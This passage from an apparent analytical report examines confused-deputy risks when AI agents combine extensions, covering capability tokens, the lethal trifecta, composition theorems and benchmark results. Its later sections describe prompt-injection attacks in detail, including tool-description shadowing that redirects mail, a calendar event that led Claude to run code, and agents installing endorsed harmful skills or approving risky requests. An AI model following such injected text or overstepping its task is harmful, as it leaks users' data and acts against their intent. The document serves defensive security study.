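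1. Tymshare gives the compiler a token for STAT and nothing else in SYSX.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a token for the output file.
3. The compiler writes statistics with Tymshare's token and debugging output with the user's.

The user has no token for BILL, so has none to hand over. The original attack combined a file name from the user with a permission from Tymshare. Nobody can combine the two if a reference to a file always comes with the right to use it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show a version for Unix. A separate launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to look up the user's file name.

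Even so, capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. According to *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), capabilities stop an attacker from supplying the reference to a protected object, but they don't always stop an attacker from influencing how the deputy uses a reference it already holds. For example, an attacker may control a value that the deputy then writes to a protected location. Even with capabilities, Hardy's users could have done a mild version of this by compiling odd programs to distort the statistics in STAT.

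This is the main difficulty for an agent. Suppose the runtime gives the model separate tokens for reading events, reading documents and sending mail, and requires it to name one in each call. The authority is no longer ambient, because the model selects the permission it uses. But if the invitation can cause the model to send a message, it can presumably also cause it to name the mail token.

Miller and colleagues had anticipated much of this objection. They wrote that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. Separate keys don't help a person who tries every key on the ring until the door opens. The deputy has to remember what each key is for, which it can do only if each key comes with a request that explains its purpose. An agent usually gets its permissions when the user installs an extension, long before there is a task to connect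 them to.

A participant in *Confused deputy*, an online discussion among capability researchers, noted that a deputy is safe from such attacks if it refers to things only through capabilities. The participant called this a severe restriction that many ordinary programs don't meet. Today's agents are even further from meeting it, because the model refers to recipients, files and web addresses by writing their names as text.

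Advocates of capabilities reply that the agent should hold fewer tokens, issued for one task at a time. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component turns the user's authorization into an initial grant that limits the purpose, the operations and where data may go. When an agent passes part of the task to another agent, it can narrow the grant but not widen it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This would stop the salary request, because the employee is part of the chain and has no access to the database. It wouldn't stop the calendar attack by itself, because the stranger isn't part of that chain. The chain runs from the user to the agent, and both are allowed to send mail.

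Per-task tokens help more in that case. For the request to prepare for tomorrow's meetings and mail a briefing to a colleague, the agent could receive one token to read tomorrow's events, another to read the related notes, and a third to send one message to that colleague. The invitation could then no longer redirect the message to an outside address, but it could still influence the briefing's contents, including whether the model copies in something the colleague shouldn't see.

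In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a system of this kind. The model proposes a tool call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for that call, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. Under their banking policy, the agent must have obtained permission to check the balance before it can get a token to send money. That token works once and expires after 30 seconds. In one small test, the agent received only the four tokens its task required, out of eight available.

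But the model also declares the intent, so an attacker can influence that too. Suresh and Gao state that limiting tokens isn't enough when an attacker changes the details of an otherwise legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment. Their system also checks where sensitive details came from and rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. They evaluated it on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks in which some tool outputs contain injected instructions.

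| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate, without → with AGENTCAP | Drop in task success when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 2.0 points |

The reductions are large and the downsides moderate, but the benchmark runs don't show how much the tokens contributed, because Suresh and Gao compared no protection with the full system, which also checks where details came from. In one of their small tests, an agent whose tokens had only a time limit and a call limit made eight calls before the allowance ran out, although the legitimate workflow was shorter.

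The zeros for GPT-5.4 may also overstate how well the policies work. Some of the attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used gaps in the policy, such as a sensitive argument that nobody had marked for checking. The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks, so the same gaps were presumably there for GPT-5.4, which may not have fallen for those attacks. Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

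They also knew the benchmark's user tasks when they wrote the policies. A real user may ask an agent to "deal with whatever came in today", which doesn't specify a recipient or a document. The runtime then has to issue broad tokens, ask the user during the task, or divide the tokens among separate contexts so that the model reading the invitations can't send mail. Even a well-defined task can need a risky pair of tokens. To send the briefing, the agent must be able to both read private notes and send a message.

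## Why safe extensions can form an unsafe set

Each extension a user installs adds its permissions to those the agent already has. By default, an agent with n extensions holds the union of their permissions, P = P<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ P<sub>n</sub>, where P<sub>i</sub> is the set of permissions of extension i. A user who approved the calendar, files and mail extensions one at a time considered each short list separately and may never have seen the combined list.

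Some risks appear only when all the extensions' permissions are listed together. A forbidden combination is a group of abilities that a policy allows individually but not together. Such rules long predate AI agents. Many companies, for example, don't let the same employee approve and pay invoices, because that employee could then pay an invoice they had made up.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known forbidden combination for agents comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. It consists of:

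- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data out.

The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, the private data is the target, and the outward channel carries that data to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

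Suppose a policy forbids the trifecta, and a reviewer applies it to the calendar, files and mail extensions. The reviewer counts strangers' invitations as untrusted content, the user's documents as private data, and sending mail as external communication.

| Installed set | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | no | yes | no | passes |
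| Files | yes | no | no | passes |
| Mail | no | no | yes | passes |
| Calendar and files | yes | yes | no | passes |
| Calendar and mail | no | yes | yes | passes |
| Files and mail | yes | no | yes | passes |
| All three | yes | yes | yes | fails |

With only the calendar and files extensions, the model can receive the stranger's instruction and read the confidential document, but it has no tool for sending the document anywhere. With calendar and mail, the stranger may get the model to send a message, but the model can't access the document. With files and mail, the model could send the document, but it reads nothing a stranger wrote. A reviewer could therefore check and approve every extension and every pair, and still miss the problem with combining all three.

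A set of extensions that passes this policy can still do harm. If the agent has calendar and mail extensions, a stranger might get it to send insulting messages in the user's name. An invitation that led the agent to delete files would also fall outside the trifecta, since no data would leave. Meta's Rule of Two, a later guideline, treats making changes as seriously as communicating externally.

The table also somewhat understates how many pairs fail. The user's own events are private too, and if the policy counts them, calendar and mail fail as a pair. Files and mail also fail if some of the documents came from other people. Outward communication is probably the hardest property to classify. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image or produces a link for the user to click. A weather tool that sends a place name to a remote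 server could send a sentence from a private document in the same field.

A single extension can also have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read the user's private code and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read. A mail extension that can read the inbox and send messages has all three properties too, because incoming mail is private and can come from strangers. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that each had all three. Reviewing extensions one at a time can catch these cases, but not the set in the table.

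### How many sets there are to review

A user with 15 extensions has 105 pairs (15 × 14 / 2) and 455 triples (15 × 14 × 13 / 6), which few people would review by hand. A sixteenth extension adds another 15 pairs and 105 triples.

A reviewer can check a policy like the trifecta without examining every combination of extensions. They can record which of the three properties each extension has, then check whether all three occur anywhere in the installed set. For 15 extensions, this takes 15 classifications and one check. Fixing a set that fails is harder. Suppose each of the 15 extensions has exactly one of the properties, with five extensions for each. Then 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 of the 455 possible triples are unsafe, and the user has to remove all five extensions of one kind before the set passes.

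The number of pairs and triples matters more when the danger lies in details that no such classification records. For example, Gandhi and colleagues described a backup skill and a debugging skill that share a folder. To notice the shared folder, someone has to compare the two skills or trace every file that each reads and writes.

It's also unclear who should review a combination of extensions. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. But MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and a vendor can't fix a combination that the user put together.

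### Spera's theorem

In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ models the problem mathematically, starting with a finite set V of abilities and a set of rules. A rule S → T means that a system with every ability in S gains every ability in T. This structure is called a directed hypergraph. Its nodes are the abilities, and an arrow can start at several nodes together, rather than at just one as in an ordinary directed graph. Some abilities form a forbidden set F.

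The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), contains everything the system can eventually reach from A. To compute it:

1. Start with A.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all in the current set, and add its results.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Since V is finite, this ends after at most |V| rounds. The set A is safe if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅, meaning that the system can't reach anything forbidden.

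Spera proves that two sets A and B can both be safe while A ∪ B is unsafe. The proof uses three abilities, V = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}, with F = {f} and the single rule {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} → {f}.

- Let A = {u<sub>1</sub>}. The rule also needs u<sub>2</sub>, so it doesn't apply, and cl(A) = {u<sub>1</sub>}. A is safe.
- Let B = {u<sub>2</sub>}. By the same reasoning, cl(B) = {u<sub>2</sub>}, and B is safe.
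- A ∪ B = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} meets both conditions, so cl(A ∪ B) = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}. This contains f, so A ∪ B is unsafe.

The trifecta has the same form with one more condition: {private data, untrusted content, outward communication} → {leak}. Suppose a company approves extensions in two bundles, with calendar and files in one and mail in the other. Each bundle is safe alone, but combining them makes a leak possible. There are three ways to split the trifecta like this. For a rule with k conditions and a forbidden result, *Safety as Computation* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2<sup>k−1</sup> − 1 pairs of safe sets whose union is unsafe, one for each way to split the conditions into two non-empty groups. This assumes that no smaller group of the conditions is already unsafe.

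### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its abilities is removed. The three abilities of the trifecta are a minimal unsafe set. Spera shows that every subset of a safe set is also safe, because removing abilities from a system can't let it reach anything new. A set is therefore unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set.

Checking extensions one at a time is enough only if every minimal unsafe set contains a single ability. In that case, any unsafe union includes an extension that is unsafe by itself, and a separate check would find it. A minimal unsafe set with two or more abilities can be split between extensions that are each safe, so separate checks can miss it. Separate checks therefore work for a rule such as "no outward communication" but not for one that forbids only a combination of abilities.

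The model leaves out two features of real agents. An extension that blocks calls, such as SkillGuard, can make a set safer, but the model's rules can only add abilities. A language model may also ignore the stranger's instruction, whereas the rules apply whenever their conditions hold. The closure therefore contains what could happen, but doesn't show how likely it is.

### How hard it is to check a set

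Checking one particular set is easy. Spera's algorithm keeps a counter of unmet conditions for each rule, lowers the counter each time a condition is met, and applies the rule when the counter reaches zero. It runs in O(n + mk) time, where n is the number of abilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in any rule. A runtime could repeat this check whenever the user installs an extension.

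*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the model into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. In this form, deciding whether a set is safe is P-complete, a standard result for rules of this kind. A computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, but dividing the work among many processors probably can't make it much faster.

Some of Spera's other complexity results are either wrong or contradict widely held beliefs about computation. By definition, we can check whether a set B is minimally unsafe by computing its closure, then computing it again with each ability removed in turn. This takes |B| + 1 runs of a fast algorithm. Both papers say the problem is coNP-complete, but no fast method is known for any coNP-complete problem, and one could exist only if P = NP.

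Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow because there may be so many. If a forbidden outcome requires ten conditions, and each condition has its own two extensions that can meet it, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. But a runtime can check whether the current set is safe without listing them.

Spera also gives a P-completeness proof for a different question, whether a set yields anything new through a rule with several conditions. A program can answer this by following the single-condition rules as far as they go and then checking each remaining rule once. That takes little more than a search through an ordinary graph, which most researchers believe is easier than a P-complete problem.

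Another theorem in the first paper is that the gain from added abilities is submodular, meaning each addition brings less as the set grows. The three-ability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> each add one ability alone, but together they add three. The paper's guarantee for a method of choosing which abilities to add also fails, because it depends on this theorem.

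None of these errors affects the theorem about unions, whose proof is short and correct.

### How much of the theorem is new

Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof that safety is not preserved when AI systems combine their abilities, but concedes that the underlying effect is "not a new mathematical observation". It was already known in logic programming, where conjunctive rules have the form "if all of these hold, so does that", and security researchers have studied attacks that combine privileges for decades. In the Datalog paper, Spera derives the theorem from a single rule, p<sub>1</sub> ∧ p<sub>2</sub> ⇒ q, and concludes that the same effect will occur in any system with conjunctive rules.

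The theorem comes close to restating what a joint condition means, which is that if an outcome needs two things, neither is enough alone. It is useful for agents mostly because it supplies precise terms, such as closure and minimal unsafe set, for a problem people tend to describe with examples.

Spera also argues that an ordinary graph can't represent the failure. This is true if every arrow means that one ability is enough to gain another, because anything reachable from A ∪ B is then reachable from A or from B alone. But a designer can add a node for "u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> together" that counts as reached only when both are present. Spera accepts that such a graph can express the failure and objects only that the added node isn't a real ability of the system, so the limitation is one of notation.

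It is harder to find out which rules belong in the model. The theorem assumes the rule {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} → {f}, but someone has to determine whether a real agent with the calendar, files and mail extensions would leak a document. Spera's data don't cover this. In 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two benchmarks, at least one step needed several others jointly. These are ordinary dependencies, like needing both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip, and Spera doesn't present them as safety failures.

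### Secure systems that leak when connected

Researchers working on military computers had found a related problem in the 1980s. They wanted systems that could handle both secret and unclassified information without revealing anything secret to users without clearance, even if a hostile program was running inside. One definition of this was noninterference, which a system satisfies if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs leaves the unclassified outputs unchanged.

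This definition fits only systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Daryl McCullough extended it to systems that can produce different outputs from the same inputs (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997, *A General Theory of Security Properties*). In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy such a property but lose it when connected.

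A small example shows how this can happen. It uses the operation x ⊕ y, which gives 1 if the bits x and y differ and 0 if they are equal.

1. A device receives two secret bits, a and b, and generates a random bit r. It sends r to a secret output and a ⊕ b ⊕ r to a public output. Because r is random, the public bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a and b are, so it reveals nothing.
2. A second device copies its secret input to its secret output. It has no public output, so it also reveals nothing.
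3. An engineer connects the two in a loop, so that r leaves the first device, passes through the second and returns as b.
4. The public output is now a ⊕ r ⊕ r. Since r ⊕ r = 0, this equals a, and the secret bit is public.

Each device works as before, and r never leaves the secret wiring. This failure is more troubling than the one in Spera's theorem because each device here would pass a full analysis of what it can leak. Reading every line of an extension's code may not be enough to predict what happens when it runs alongside others. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), from a project that included McCullough, makes a similar point about large systems. Developers usually verify only the parts that matter for security, and a user may be able to combine what two of those parts reveal.

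The example depends on the loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that systems with noninterference keep it when connected without feedback. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) likewise shows that several such properties are preserved when systems are connected in a one-way chain, but generally not when outputs loop back.

Agents have a lot of feedback, because each tool's output goes into the prompt for the next call. Text from the files extension can even return to that extension as an argument in a later call. The theorem about systems without feedback therefore helps little here. An agent also does not satisfy noninterference to begin with, because its model reads private and public text together and writes messages that depend on both.

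Some stricter properties do hold when components are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. If every component has it, so does any system built from them. McLean found that separability also holds, even with feedback. Separability allows no interaction between secret and public activity, which Zakinthinos and Lee compare to running two separate systems.

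Checking components one at a time can therefore work, but the property has to be strict, which rules out some useful functions. For example, a company could require that no extension communicate outward. If every extension meets that requirement, so does the whole set, but the agent can't mail the briefing.

### The four-premise argument

The calendar, file and mail apps on a phone may together have the same permissions as the three extensions, but a stranger's invitation doesn't normally cause the mail app to send out a document. This combination is harmless because the text one app displays doesn't direct the others. In Spera's terms, the phone has the three abilities but lacks the rule that turns them into a leak.

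An agent has that rule if four premises hold:

1. A declared limit binds only the extension's own code and credentials.
2. One agent holds every extension's permissions.
3. Any extension's text can influence any call.
4. Nothing checks whose text prompted a call.

Each extension can therefore cause anything that the whole set permits, and so can anyone whose text it brings into the context. In the terms of Miller's thesis, the extension's permissions are still P<sub>i</sub>, but its authority is the union P. Even a skill that consists only of instructions and has no permissions of its own has this authority.

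Suppose the invitation contains an instruction to mail the confidential document to the stranger. The model may follow it and write the necessary calls (premise 3). The agent has permission to read the document and send the message (premise 2). The calendar extension's read-only limit doesn't stop the calls because they go to other extensions (premise 1), and no check blocks them for being prompted by a stranger (premise 4). This reasoning doesn't depend on the calendar or mail, so it applies to any extension's text and any permission in the set.

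When extensions share an agent's context, installing a powerful one increases what every other extension can cause the agent to do. If an extension reads text written by strangers, installing it exposes all of the agent's existing permissions to them.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and each of the main remedies works by making one of them false.

**Tracking the origin of data** makes premise 1 false, because a limit can then follow data after it leaves the extension. If the runtime labels the document confidential when the files extension returns it, and enforces that label, no extension can send the document to an outside address.

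**Reducing permissions as sources mix** makes premise 2 false. When the invitation enters the context, the runtime could withdraw permission to send mail for the rest of the session. The model might still write a call to send mail, but it would fail.

**Separating contexts** makes premise 3 false. One model could read the invitations and pass only the meeting times to the model that writes the mail, so the stranger's paragraphs never reach the second model.

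**Checking each call** makes premise 4 false. The runtime could detect that the address appears only in the invitation, then refuse to send the message or ask the user first.

Tracking origins and checking calls overlap in practice, because a runtime often enforces labels when the agent makes a call. But they can prevent different harms. A label on the document can keep it from leaving even if nobody knows whose text prompted the call, while checking who prompted the call can stop the stranger from sending an insulting message that contains no private data.

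Some of the premises are more likely to hold than others. Premise 1 holds for the declarations common today, including those that a service or an operating system enforces, and premise 2 describes the default arrangement. Premise 4 weakens if the runtime asks for confirmation and the user recognizes that they didn't make the request.

Premise 3 is the most open to dispute, because text that can influence a call may not do so. Willison wrote in 2025 that a model asked to summarize a page containing a hostile instruction had "a very good chance" of obeying it. In the SkillGuard tests, attack success rates varied widely between agents. The conclusion therefore describes the most an extension could cause, and how often that happens depends partly on the model.

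Better training can lower these rates, but it can't make premise 3 entirely false as long as the text and the calls share a context. The invitation has to influence the briefing for the agent to include the meeting time.

Text can influence only the calls that the model writes after reading it, so "any call" is also slightly too broad. If the agent had sent the briefing before opening the invitation, the stranger could not have affected that message.

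## How one extension's text comes to use another's permissions

The stranger's invitation shows one way text from one extension can lead the agent to use another, and researchers have found several more. Some need a malicious extension author, but others can cause harm even if everyone involved is honest.

| What enters the context | What the model takes it to mean | Whose permission the agent uses | Who has to be malicious |
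|---|---|---|---|
| A tool description that also covers other tools | A rule for using those tools | The other extension's, or the agent's own | The author of the description |
| Outside content that an honest extension returns | Part of the user's task | Any other extension's | The outsider who wrote the content |
| An item that one extension has found | What the next action should apply to | That of the extension that acts | Nobody |
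| An endorsement of a new extension | Proof that it is safe to install | The agent's own, to install extensions | The new extension's author, but not the endorser |
| Advice about a request | Approval of the request | The agent's own, to grant requests | Nobody |
| A file or setting that another extension left behind | A fact, or something the user wants done | Any that the agent has when it reads the file | Nobody, though attackers can exploit it |

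### Tool descriptions that redirect other tools

The best-known demonstration comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents. The company connected the coding agent Cursor to two MCP servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending mail and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description also contained a made-up technical rule that the mail tool had to send all messages to a certain address. When the user asked the agent to mail someone, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

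This attack is called shadowing. The attacker's text came in through one server's description, and the user's mail went out through the other server, with that server's permission. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), who catalogue 31 kinds of attack on MCP agents in *MCPXKIT*, note that the malicious tool's description only has to be in the context; the user never has to call the tool. According to *MCP-38* (2026), text in a tool's response can have the same effect, and the attacker may add a BCC recipient rather than replace the address. Willison considers agents extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks of this sort.

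In another experiment, Invariant Labs got an agent to send private data to the malicious server. The server offered a tool for adding numbers, and the tool's description falsely presented the contents of two files as a required input. One file held credentials for other servers, and the other was a private login key. The agent read both with its own file access and passed their contents to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor, the code editor running the agent, asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the whole argument.

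A malicious server therefore needs no access to files or mail of its own, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Revoking only the permissions of the server that supplied the description doesn't stop shadowing either, because the harmful call goes to the trusted server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this in a simplified model of an agent.

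A server can also change its description after the user has approved it. If the server then shadows a trusted tool, the user sees only trusted tools in the agent's log. In Invariant Labs' log, only the call's arguments showed that the mail had gone to a different recipient.

Some tool descriptions divert work from other tools. Guo and colleagues describe a malicious mail tool whose description falsely presents the existing mail tool as unavailable, so the model picks the malicious one and gives it the message. Words such as "recommended" in a description can also sway the model's choice. This tactic gives the tool's author the user's data rather than another extension's permissions, and it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary promotion.

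Anthropic bans much of this from its extension directory. Descriptions there must not interfere with calls to other tools, push Claude to call tools the user didn't ask for, or contain hidden instructions. Anthropic's *Review criteria* also rules out descriptions that promote products. These rules apply only to extensions in the directory. A remote server can change after its first review, so Anthropic keeps reviewing the ones it lists.

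Invariant Labs' experiments show how the attack works, but they date from April 2025, involved one agent and were published without a success rate. Loading tools on demand may have reduced the opportunity for this attack since then, because the adding tool's description might not be in the context when the user sends mail. The server's general instructions could still be there.

### Calendar events and Claude Desktop Extensions

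An honest extension can bring in hostile text that somebody else wrote. In February 2026 a security company published a real example that closely resembles the calendar attack, in LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. LayerX sells browser security products, so it has an interest in such findings. Its attack went as follows:

1. The user asked Claude to check their latest calendar events and "take care of it".
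2. The Google Calendar connector returned an event whose text contained instructions to download a code project and run its build file.
3. Claude treated these instructions as part of the user's task and wrote calls to another extension, one that can run commands on the computer.
4. That extension ran the project's code with the user's full privileges, because desktop extensions have no sandbox.

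Text from the calendar thus used the other extension's permission to run code. The event contained no disguised text or special formatting. LayerX argued that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs code unless the user has explicitly consented at least once, and that nothing built into Claude prevented this. It said the flaw affected more than 10,000 users across 50 extensions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, LayerX's own researcher rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 on a standard scale.

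Anthropic declined to fix the problem, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". It described Claude Desktop's MCP support as a local development tool whose users choose the servers and grant the permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The company told Security Boulevard that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls form the security boundary (*Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*).

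LayerX and Anthropic largely agree about what happened but disagree about what the user had consented to. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared, and Anthropic attributed this to a setting the user had chosen. Someone who lets a command tool run without prompts may mean to allow this only for their own requests, but on Anthropic's view the setting also covers requests that arrive in a calendar event. Anthropic compared installing these servers to installing other third-party software, though most installed programs don't run commands because of text in a calendar.

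However, the user's request was vague, and a programmer might well put a build task in their own calendar and expect an agent to carry it out. The figure of 10,000 users is also hard to interpret, because LayerX didn't report how many had both kinds of extension and had turned off prompts.

The problem isn't specific to Claude. Security Boulevard noted that the security firm Miggo had reported a month earlier that attackers could use calendar invitations to extract private data through Google's Gemini.

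Anthropic later loosened one form of isolation in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Cowork used to run local MCP servers inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only what the user shares with it. Anthropic moved the servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit inside it, broke when it updated, and sometimes needed access to local databases. Cowork now treats them like any other software a user might install, as Claude Desktop already did.

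In the same article, Anthropic warns that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data" and that a trusted tool's output can still carry an attack. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect results before they enter the context. The article describes no new barrier between desktop extensions.

### One extension's output as another's target

An extension's output can also cause harm without containing any instructions. Suppose the files extension returns a confidential document along with the meeting notes, and the model attaches both to the emailed briefing. The agent has then used the mail extension's permission to send a document it should have left out, even though no outsider interfered.

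Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested this and two related channels with a benchmark called SCR-Bench. It uses simulated files, services and approval systems, and a trial counts as harmful only if the agent reaches a defined bad outcome there, not if it merely describes a harmful action.

The risk of a particular sequence of skills can be written as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability of harm if it does. If the first skill finds a file, q goes up because the second skill now has something to act on. If the first skill endorses the second, the agent may be more likely to use the second and less likely to examine what it does, so both a and q can go up.

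The first part of the benchmark contains 150 pairs of skills. One skill in each pair can only read and search, and the other can act, for example by changing access rights, configuring a network or scheduling a program. Xie and colleagues ran each pair five times on nine models under each of five conditions. A trial counted as harmful only if the first skill found a target and the second changed that same target.

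| Condition | Average share of harmful trials |
|---|---|
| Control | 0% |
| Search skill only | 0% |
| Action skill only | 1.4% |
| Both skills, ordinary task wording | 33.6% |
| Both skills, with instructions to find a target and act on it | 35.9% |

The rates in the last two rows are close, so most of the models that connected the skills did so without explicit instructions. The contrast with the first three rows is less informative than it looks, because harm required a target from one skill and an action by the other. A trial with only one skill could therefore hardly count as harmful. The highest rate for any model with the action skill alone was 1.7%.

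Results also varied widely among the models behind the 33.6% average. With ordinary wording, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Explicit instructions were meant to confirm that each sequence could run, but even with them, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models caused harm in fewer than 5% of trials. These models may have refused the task or failed to complete it, and the rates don't distinguish between the two.

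### Endorsements taken as proof of safety

The second part tests whether one skill can get the agent to install another. In a simulated marketplace, the agent decides whether to install a harmful skill. It gets no outside opinion in the control condition, while in the other condition a skill that appears to do security reviews first assesses the harmful skill favorably. Each of five models made 401 decisions per condition.

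The models installed the harmful skill in an average of 1.10% of trials without the endorsement and 83.89% with it. With the endorsement, four of the five models installed it in more than 96% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25%.

When an agent installs a skill because another extension endorsed it, the agent uses its own permission to install extensions. This can be more serious than a single bad tool call because the new skill's instructions can then affect later work. An endorser that carelessly misses a threat could give the same favorable assessment as a dishonest one.

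Considering a security review is reasonable, and many people would install a program that their security software had cleared. But the review reaches the model as text from another extension, and the model may have no good way to check whether that extension is competent to judge others. The experiment compared only an endorsement with no endorsement, so it doesn't show whether an endorsement from an obviously unqualified skill would have worked as well, or whether a warning would have stopped the installation.

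### Advice taken as approval

Companies often separate advice from approval. A risk analyst may consider a payment acceptable, but a manager still has to authorize it. The third part of SCR-Bench tests whether models keep this distinction. It contains 118 decisions about risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy, human resources and operational safety. Ten models faced each decision five times with three kinds of context:

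- In the control condition, the context was unrelated to the decision.
- In the second condition, it was an ordinary description of a related task, with no output from another skill.
- In the third condition, another skill gave an assessment of the request that sounded somewhat like an authorization but wasn't one.

On average, the models approved 15.7% of risky requests in the control condition, 27.0% with the related task description and 34.0% with the other skill's assessment.

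Only the last figure involves a second skill. The 71.8% relative increase highlighted in the paper's abstract compares the first two conditions, so it measures the effect of a related task description, not the effect of one extension on another. The second skill's assessment added another 7 points.

Xie and colleagues also tested milder advice, in which the other skill reported only findings or weak assessments, on the 52 cases that met a stricter standard. The models approved 14.6% of requests in the control condition, 18.4% with the mild advice, 35.1% with only a related task description and 39.6% with the stronger assessment. Approvals were about half as common with the mild advice as with the description alone. For three of the ten models, even the stronger assessment led to fewer approvals than the description did.

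The evidence is considerably weaker for advice than for endorsements. A strongly worded opinion from another skill can raise approvals somewhat, but plain findings seem to do little harm and may make some models more careful.

### How the models differed

The table shows the percentage of harmful trials for each model in each of the three parts of SCR-Bench. A dash means Xie and colleagues reported no result.

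| Model | Acting on a found target: action skill only → both skills | Installing a harmful skill: no endorsement → endorsement | Approving a risky request: unrelated context → related task → another skill's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 → 48.1 | – | 2.9 → 10.2 → 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 → 4.4 | 0 → 96.5 | 9.5 → 7.1 → 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.3 | 0 → 25.2 | 2.0 → 10.0 → 17.6 |
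| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 8.7 → 9.6 → 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 → 30.0 | 5.5 → 97.8 | 10.0 → 30.1 → 35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 → 75.5 | 0 → 100 | 19.4 → 31.9 → 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 → 91.5 | – | 26.9 → 40.6 → 43.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3 → 81.9 → 88.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 → 25.5 | – | 10.5 → 8.9 → 17.4 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 → 26.4 | – | 20.1 → 40.0 → 52.9 |

A model that does well in one part may do badly in another. Claude Opus 4.5 never caused harm when it had both a search skill and an action skill, but it installed the harmful skill every time another skill endorsed it. A newer version isn't always safer. GPT-5.5 acted on the targets it found about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4 did.

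Newer models have replaced the ones in this table, and the tests took place in simulated environments, so the figures are better evidence that these channels exist than of how often current agents fail. They also show a limit of defenses against prompt injection, because a filter that searches for hostile instructions would find none in an accurate list of files or a sincere but mistaken review.

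Even a small risk for each sequence of skills could add up. Xie and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of N possible sequences ends in harm as 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>, where r is now the average risk per sequence. Fifteen extensions form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. If the average risk were 0.1%, a figure used here only for illustration, the formula would give about 19%. They offer the formula as a rough way to add up risks and don't claim that real failures are independent.

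### Shared files and settings

Text can also leave the context and return in a later session. For example, one extension has the agent save a file, which the agent then reads while using a different extension. By then the earlier conversation is gone, and the file may not show which extension influenced it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 270 test cases built around files that persist between sessions. In one, a skill for summarizing customer records leads the agent to save the summary with a note that contains a request for an additional upload. In a later session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to a company portal. A second skill directs the agent to carry out any saved requests, so the agent also sends a copy to the attacker.

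The cases cover three kinds of planted content:

- **Instructions**, such as the request for an additional upload.
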